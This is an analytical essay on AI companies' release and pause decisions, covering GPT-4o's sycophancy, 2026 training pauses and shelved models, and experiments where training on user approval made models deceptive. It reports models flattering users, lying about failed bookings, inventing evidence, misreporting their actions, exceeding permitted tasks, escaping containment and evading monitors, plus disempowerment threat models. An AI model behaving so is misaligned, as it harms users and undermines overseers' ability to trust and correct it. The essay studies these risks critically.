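The most informative data would come from safety methods that some companies could use before others. For each company, researchers would need the release date and capability planned for the next model before the method arrived, and the actual date and capability afterwards. They would also need to know which launches managers had delayed over a flaw, and how soon those launches went ahead once a fix existed. They could then use incident counts from the following year or two to measure how much of the predicted reduction in harm occurred. Companies keep most of these records private, but outside evaluators with employee-level access could collect them without publishing the release plans.

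## Do developers hold back when they know of a flaw?

Outsiders rarely learn what a company knew about a product when it decided to release it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an exception. The company published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, gives a third, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts agree on most events but differ on how much OpenAI's staff understood before the launch.

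### How the GPT-4o update reached the public

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

A useful signal like this can still change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 70 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. If it counts for 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. OpenAI's changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they had a similar effect,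 weakening the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then used people's preferences to help choose which version to release. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, they compared how a small share of users responded to each one. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team, led by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

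OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also counted such ratings in its A/B tests, a weakness in this procedure that neither account spells out. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a test, so the good result was weak evidence that the training had gone right.

OpenAI had a check that didn't depend on users' ratings. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the model at length in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH "off". HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

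The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they offered little help. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as ones about suicide or health, but it had no release test for sycophancy, and its managers went ahead with the launch.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and the most vocal users complained right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery while engineers prepared to restore an older version. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

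### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", and that some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

Both statements could be true. OpenAI's sentence covers only the hands-on testing, so staff might have discussed sycophancy in a Slack channel without recording it as a test finding. Someone might also have recorded a complaint about over-the-top validation as one about tone. The Times article describes the channel before it describes the decision to launch, which suggests the discussion came first, but it gives no date.

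The difference matters in judging whether OpenAI knowingly deployed a flawed model. By OpenAI's account, staff knew that sycophancy was a general risk and sensed that something was wrong with this model, but nobody had clearly connected the two, which is closer to negligence. The company had listed sycophancy among the behaviours its models should avoid, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

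According to the employees, people in the company had identified the flaw. The release counts as knowing deployment if they also realised the flaw could hurt someone, which is harder to establish. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm from chatbots that keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But her warnings began with her tests of an earlier model in 2020, and OpenAI says deeply personal advice was not a primary focus when it made the update.

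Some staff had noticed the flattery, and others had seen signs that users were becoming too attached, but it isn't clear that anyone who approved the launch had connected the two. Both sources also have interests to protect. OpenAI had good reason to describe the failure as a gap in testing, and employees may remember their own warnings as sharper than they were.

### The older version and the return of GPT-4o

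OpenAI's choice of which version to restore is much clearer evidence that it knew of the flaw. The company went back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI chose GG because an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It accepted only part of the loss that a full fix required, removing the worst version but keeping a milder form of the flaw in a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

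In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help if people eventually tire of flattery. But HH had also done well on daily return, which measures more than how much users like a single answer. So whether the change reduces flattery depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction.

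Evidence of possible harm grew over the following months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Such cases can't show how many crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who are already unhappy may use a chatbot more.

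In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users hated the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within days Sam Altman announced that paying customers could have the old model back. He later admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

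Restoring GPT-4o in August is a stronger example of knowing deployment than the April launch. By then OpenAI had acknowledged the sycophancy, its head of safety systems had given an internal presentation on protecting vulnerable users, and a safer replacement was already running. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because customers asked for it, though presumably not in the version it had withdrawn in April. Its reasons weren't purely commercial. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Suddenly removing a chatbot can also hurt people who have come to depend on it. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson compared it to losing a friend, and she thought that some isolated users could benefit from practising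 social skills with a friendly model.

The safer model remained under commercial pressure. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new version wasn't connecting with users. The attached memo's goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. That month, a team from Stanford and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality.

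OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez put at about 100,000 people. That figure somewhat understates its appeal, because only subscribers had access. OpenAI explained in its announcement that most people had moved to a newer model, and that this model now offered the warmth and creative help they had missed. It didn't mention safety. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and some devoted users began building their own versions that way. The retirement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI withdraws models because of known flaws, since by then it had little to lose by withdrawing this one.

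### What each field could have changed

A test for sycophancy would probably have made the most difference to the April launch. OpenAI was already developing such tests but had not made them part of the launch process. Changes to internal governance could have had the same effect without a test, for instance by letting the Model Behavior team stop a release until someone investigated the team's doubts.

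Technical work on reward signals might have prevented the flaw. But a less flattering candidate would still have had to beat HH in the A/B test, and might have lost because it flattered users less, which is also what made it safer. To avoid that, engineers would have had to change how OpenAI chose between candidates as well as how it trained them.

OpenAI knew about the flattery by the time of the rollback, but removing it meant losing GG's gains in mathematics and coding. Alignment research could have helped most at that point, by finding a way to remove the flattery and keep those gains. OpenAI did not offer a less validating default model until August.

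OpenAI had a safer model than GPT-4o, but some customers rejected it. A better test or a better model therefore wouldn't have settled whether to bring GPT-4o back. Technical researchers could try to separate warmth from flattery, which is roughly what OpenAI attempted in later versions by letting users adjust the tone. If the two can't be separated well enough, only a change in the commercial consequences would have given OpenAI a reason to refuse. A limit on flattery in every chatbot would have changed them, and the prospect of losing lawsuits over ChatGPT might have. But in August 2025 no court had decided such a case, and paying customers were already protesting.

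### The decisions of 2026

There were more examples of restraint the next year, most of them in response to a different kind of flaw. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported cases in which models under test took unplanned or forbidden actions, sometimes reaching the internet and intruding on outside sites, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. The table compares six decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic each made on their own. No regulator or court is known to have ordered any of them.

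| Decision | What the company knew | Competition and outside pressure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Its models were near some danger thresholds, but tests could not show whether they had crossed them | Rivals were advancing and Washington favoured growth over safety rules | Anthropic has revised the policy at least four more times |
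| Anthropic pauses some training, summer | Its models had acted without authorisation in tests | The incidents were public, and OpenAI had announced a pause of its own | The pause ended after several weeks |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | The model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack capability | Rivalry with Anthropic, and scrutiny after the July incidents | Paying users have access, and a successor is out |
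| OpenAI pauses training, September | Its containment had failed | Public concern, and rivals whose standards it didn't know | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety tests | Months of scrutiny, with a developer conference the next day | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
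| Anthropic delays its next model, 30 November | No specific flaw, by its chief executive's account | Protests and criticism soon after its stock market listing | Anthropic will review the delay in January |

### Releasing one Astra model and shelving the next

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing, in *Path to Astra*, that it was the company's first model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for such a model. The company gave it first to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

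Reduced monitorability is closer to a flaw than a capability that criminals could use. It means that people find it harder to detect misbehaviour by following a model's reasoning and actions, so a company may also miss other flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on the subject, which includes tests of whether the model could control what its written reasoning revealed or evade a monitor. In late November OpenAI acknowledged that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, and proposed that developers should have to meet monitorability standards before passing an agreed capability threshold. That statement was about models in general, so it doesn't show how large the decline was in Astra or how much weight OpenAI gave it in September.

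Evidence about Astra's behaviour is mixed. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A company can honestly cite one result as a reason for release while another suggests caution. Staged access is a compromise, although a stage of only a few days leaves little time to learn from early use.

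GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent example of test results stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted task without checking first. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that the model was less prone to give up on difficult tasks, but that the persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to exceed its instructions.

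OpenAI probably lost less business by holding this model back than it would have by withdrawing a popular one, because customers could still buy a recent model, GPT-6 Astra. Customers would also dislike this flaw, since a business that hands work to an AI agent needs to know what the agent has done. They may never complain about a flaw they enjoy, such as flattery. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves open what the company allows its own staff to run.

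OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI added filters for risky cybersecurity requests. Neither article gives the new model's results on the two tests in which GPT-6.1 had done worse. The delay worked as a release gate should if those results improved, but it would mean much less if OpenAI changed the standard instead.

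### Pausing training

Pausing training differs from withholding a finished model. It delays the next product but doesn't necessarily affect anything already on sale. Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it was the second leading company to disclose such a step.

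OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. Outsiders could confirm only part of this work. For instance, METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its internal monitoring when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared in October.

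OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Askell and colleagues described a similar problem, in which a company's willingness to be careful depends on its confidence that others will be. OpenAI did pause without that confidence, but for less than two weeks. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, although this information is commercially sensitive.

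Anthropic's announcement of 30 November was more unusual because, by the company's account, no particular problem, such as a flaw found in a finished model, had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

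Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. The gap roughly indicates how much longer Amodei thinks companies should wait if the law binds them all than Anthropic is ready to wait alone.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is only weak evidence against the view that investors always punish caution. Investors might have welcomed the delay as responsible, or taken it as a sign that the next model was very powerful. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and the company had not confirmed them.

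### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

Until 2026 Anthropic had a written rule for some of these decisions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023 for preventing catastrophes, set capability levels and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Such a promise is most valuable when a company would rather not keep it, because managers would have to explain publicly why they broke it.

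Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic (2026) now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

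Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove it was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Second, government action had been slow in a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the strictest standard of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

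These reasons concern all three research agendas. Better evaluations would make it clearer when a threshold had been crossed, technical work could make the safeguards feasible, and governments could apply the same requirements to rivals. The policy had worked better where safeguards were affordable. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, including filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons, at what it called reasonable cost.

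Competition also played a part. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic gave up the promise shortly before it would have become hard to keep. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, and that changing the policy openly was more honest. The sceptic and the company can both be right. Selection pressure acts on safety policies as well as on products, and a company with a strict policy has more to lose if its rivals have none.

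Anthropic has since slowed down twice without its old promise requiring it to, so a company can show restraint without a binding pledge. But rivals can't rely on restraint that managers may end whenever they choose. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is a much higher bar than the original rule, under which missing safeguards were enough reason to stop. In its October roadmap, the company also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

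### How much the public record can show

These cases come from two companies, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice in ways that aren't obvious. Someone who sees only the announcement can't easily tell which of these happened.

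A larger problem is that the public sees only some of these decisions. Suppose companies know of a serious flaw in 40 models, withhold 4 and release 36. If they announce every model they withhold, and outsiders learn of the flaw in only 4 of the released models, the public record contains 4 cases of each kind. Companies then appear to hold back half the time, when the true rate is 10 percent. The public record can also understate how often companies hold back, because a company that quietly fixes a flaw before it sets a release date leaves no visible trace of its caution. The 2026 cases therefore can't show how often developers hold back.

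The timing of the decisions is more informative, because each came after public incidents, criticism or scrutiny. In April 2025 testers' doubts did not stop the launch, but public ridicule ended it within days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses in 2026 followed incidents that became public. Although the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra rested on internal tests, The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it followed months of scrutiny. Amodei said Anthropic's November delay had no such trigger, but a coalition of critics had just declared the company unsafe, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its listing.

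This pattern doesn't prove that the companies cared only about their reputations. An incident embarrasses a company, but it is also evidence about the model, and it may persuade managers who doubted a test result. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to compare flaws that became public with equally serious ones that stayed private. Embedded evaluators might see both kinds. The strongest evidence of restraint would be a company giving up a popular and profitable model because of a test result that nobody outside the company knew about.

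## Does alignment training withstand selection by users and markets?

A company can also end up with an unsafe product without anyone there deciding to accept it. Its engineers may train a model to be honest and then keep adjusting it towards whatever users like, while customers and investors reward companies whose models please people most. If this pressure undoes the honesty training, alignment researchers can't claim that their work alone prevents the resulting harms.

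### Three levels of selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three, because none requires genes. The conditions can apply to a model's behaviours, whole models, and the firms that make them.

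| What competes | How it varies | What carries over | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours during training | A model gives different answers to the same prompt | Training makes the winning kind of answer more likely | High ratings or rewards |
| Models on the market | Companies sell different models and versions | Developers build on popular models and imitate rivals | Users and revenue |
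| Firms | They differ in speed and in their safety rules | They keep their routines, and others copy the ones that work | Investment, market share and survival |

A harmful trait can spread through the market even if no model changes. Suppose an honest chatbot and a flattering one start with equal numbers of users, and the honest one's user base grows by 10 percent a year while the flattering one's grows by 20 percent. After ten years, the flattering chatbot has about 70 percent of the users.

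The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread, gives the change over one period. In its simplest form:

change in average trait = covariance of growth and trait ÷ average growth

With flattery scored as 1 and honesty as 0, the covariance is 0.025 and the average growth factor is 1.15, so flattery's share rises from 50 to about 52 percent in the first year. Selection would stop if flattering and honest chatbots grew at the same rate, or if every chatbot were equally honest, because the covariance would then be zero. A longer version of the equation adds a term for changes from one generation to the next, and alignment training acts through that term.

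### Why aligned systems might lose

Hendrycks, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, expected the most influential AI agents to be "selfish", meaning that they would behave in ways that help them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intended to. In his example, one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it will sometimes do better, and companies will adopt more agents like it. A developer can therefore build a safe agent and still lose the market to less careful rivals. The argument holds only if, as Hendrycks specifies in his example, the fines for breaking the law don't exceed the profits.

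Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, made a related argument about processes that continue no matter which people or machines carry out the steps. He compared them to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In his main story, companies automate their management and then their engineering because they would otherwise fall behind. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with each other and use up resources that people need to survive. He retold the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed, and both versions ended the same way.

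If that is right, aligning or shutting down one company's system may not prevent the harm, because another company will take its place. Critch suggested reducing the competitive pressure, though he also considered work on individual systems valuable and arguably necessary. His stories illustrate a possibility but are not evidence that it is likely. He also acknowledged that competition has sometimes produced a race to the top.

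*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". Krueger, the critic of the division between accidents and misuse, is a co-author. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to labour. If AI replaced most workers, strikes would lose their force and many people would have less money to spend, so companies would have less reason to care what they wanted.

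This matters for selection because customers can reward safe products only while they have money to spend. But the argument concerns a future economy, and a 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If the loss of human income and trust disrupted the economy that pays for AI development, progress might slow before people had fully lost their influence.

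### Selection by design

AI development is more like breeding than natural selection. A developer chooses what to reward, discards candidates it dislikes and can go back to an older version. A breeder can likewise produce gentle dogs even if fierce ones would do better in the wild. On this view, a harmful trait spreads only if the developer wants it, fails to notice it or would lose too much by removing it.

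That is a good objection to treating AI development as a blind process, but the developer's control depends on the quality of its measurements. If it uses users' ratings to help choose which version to release, as happened with GPT-4o, users partly decide which traits are kept.

Customers can also select for safety. Hendrycks himself describes how people abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had a reputation for being slow, unstable and vulnerable to security threats. Microsoft ended it in 2022 and now offers a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Google Chrome. But security was only one of several reasons people left. Users could also see that pages were broken, while someone misled by a chatbot may never find out.

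A separate objection to Critch's story is that if each company's AI really served its owners, it would warn them that the race was destroying things they cared about, and might help them negotiate a way out. One reply is that the owners may have told the AI to consult them less often because frequent consultation made the company slower than its rivals. Each AI could then be following its instructions even though all the owners disliked the combined result. Better alignment would help such owners only if they could also reach an agreement with each other.

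### Training on users' approval

None of these arguments shows how strongly selection acts on a model after alignment training. Experiments have mostly tested this for behaviours during training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training the following spring. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training and mostly behaved well. Other AI models simulated the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards answers these users liked and away from those they disliked.

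Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, a ticket-booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had booked the ticket. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, agree with extreme political opinions, and leave out the drawbacks of risky choices. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, changed in similar ways.

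Every simulated user in these first experiments rewarded the bad answers, which makes the results less surprising. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the drug and theft conversations with a population in which only 2 percent of users did so. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from what it knew of their background. It encouraged them and gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice. A developer looking at average behaviour would barely have noticed. If the rate of harmful answers to those users rose from zero to 50 percent, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point.

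### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition more directly. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages. They always instructed the model to stay faithful to the source material.

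Models trained with text feedback beat their original versions in 50.5 to 57.5 percent of contests, depending on the model and task. GPT-4o, a more capable model, then checked 1,024 new messages of each kind for harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
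| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Unsupported figures in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Results were worse in nine of the ten comparisons. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. In another, it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

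But most of the changes were small. The paper's abstract gives relative increases, and it sometimes pairs a gain with a harm from a different model or training method. For example, its 6.3 percent increase in sales comes from training on winners alone, while its 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing comes from text feedback. In the paper's table, that 14 percent is a rise from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, or from about 23 misleading pitches to 27, which could easily be chance. The rise in unsupported figures in Qwen's posts, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be chance.

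The results also depended on who was choosing. When El and Zou replaced the audience's short biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, harmful content rose in 13 of 20 comparisons across both training methods, compared with 18 of 20 originally. Populist language and misleading sales claims rose in every case, while the other harms rose in some and fell in others. Populist language is a debatable measure of harm, since a statement can be populist and true.

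Another weakness is that El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's choices rather than from further training of any kind. Further training alone may explain some of the change. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that models became less truthful after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and that an equal amount of text from Reddit had a similar effect. The comparison is loose, because El and Zou's models were trained on their own messages.

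### Rewarding persuasion

A follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026), gives stronger evidence. It used 1,221 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with a small model as the prosecutor and a larger one as a juror. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. After each of three exchanges, the juror gave its probability of convicting. In training, the prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for the total rise in that probability.

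Training made the prosecutors more persuasive. Against a juror who began 10 percent convinced, the average rise in the juror's conviction went from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. After training, the smaller model used false information in nearly every trial against this doubtful juror, compared with 73 percent of trials against one who began undecided. The trained models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

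Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 attempts at persuasion, adjusting for differences between cases and set-ups. Honest, logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but so were misrepresenting the evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind. The reward didn't distinguish between these methods, so training could strengthen whichever were easiest for the model.

As training went on, the models became worse at recognising invented claims as false, especially when the researchers asked in the middle of a trial. Some of the inventions were therefore errors that training had rewarded rather than lies in the ordinary sense, and the models couldn't admit to errors they didn't recognise.

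Competition can bring out similar behaviour without further training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between AI agents running competing businesses. It classed 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims that the agents could have checked. Agents were more likely to send such emails when they were short of stock or had just received a misaligned email. A model's capability did not predict whether it misled others, so a customer who buys the most capable model may not get a more honest one. The study covered one type of market, and a single person checked the classifications.

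A business that buys a model can add its own pressure through the instructions it writes. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), based on 3,600 trials in fictional companies, links alignment failures to instructions that put profit first.

### Which safeguards held

Researchers tried several ways to keep the benefits of such training without the harm.

| Safeguard | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
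| Instructions to stay faithful to the source | El and Zou | Harmful content still rose in most comparisons |
| Safety examples making up as much as 75 percent of the training data | Williams and colleagues | Little less harm, but better scores on safety tests |
| An AI judge that removes harmful conversations from the training data | Williams and colleagues | Often less harm, but sometimes subtler manipulation |
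| Training the model to detect invented claims | Wei and colleagues | No reliable improvement |
| Guidance on honest methods, honest examples and a penalty for misconduct | Wei and colleagues | The best balance of persuasion and honesty |

Selection can work around a filter such as the AI judge. With the judge in place, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling, which the judge was less likely to flag and which also let the chatbot avoid admitting an error. In the conversations about drugs and theft, the judge removed most of the openly harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned to give such answers from borderline ones that the judge had let through.

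The combination that worked best changed the reward itself to penalize misconduct. With it, the two small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, two commercial models from OpenAI, although greater honesty still made them less persuasive. This is encouraging for alignment researchers, but the trials came with a complete list of evidence for checking each claim. A shop's chatbot might have a product specification that serves the same purpose, but a general chatbot giving marriage advice has nothing comparable. The same AI model also played the juror and judged the prosecutor's conduct, so misconduct that it tended to overlook could have gone unpunished.

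### What simulated audiences can show

These experiments show that ordinary training can bring out and strengthen dishonest behaviour when an audience rewards it, even in a model with prior safety training. This is enough to reject the idea that alignment training can be done once and left alone. The experiments don't measure how often real customers reward dishonesty.

Some of the simulated people were very unlike customers. One of El and Zou's sample biographies belongs to Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou did test one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent, close to what the simulation predicted. But the 38 participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and El and Zou didn't check whether they preferred the misleading ones. Williams and colleagues ran no tests with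 real users, partly because exposing people to such a chatbot might have been unethical.

Real buyers also learn more about a product after they buy it. Suppose an honest pitch sells to 50 shoppers in 100 and a false one sells to 56, with a profit of $10 on each sale. The false pitch earns $60 more before returns. If each return wipes out the $10 profit and costs another $15 to process, the false pitch earns less than the honest one once more than about 4 percent of its buyers send the product back. A model trained on profit after returns would then learn to be honest, while one trained on the shopper's first choice would learn to lie. El and Zou similarly note that real users might penalise invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge.

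This correction works when a watch case turns out not to be silicone, but it works badly for flattery, poor medical advice or political falsehoods, because people may never connect the harm with its source. Simulations may also become more realistic as people let AI agents shop for them, since real buyers would then be models too.

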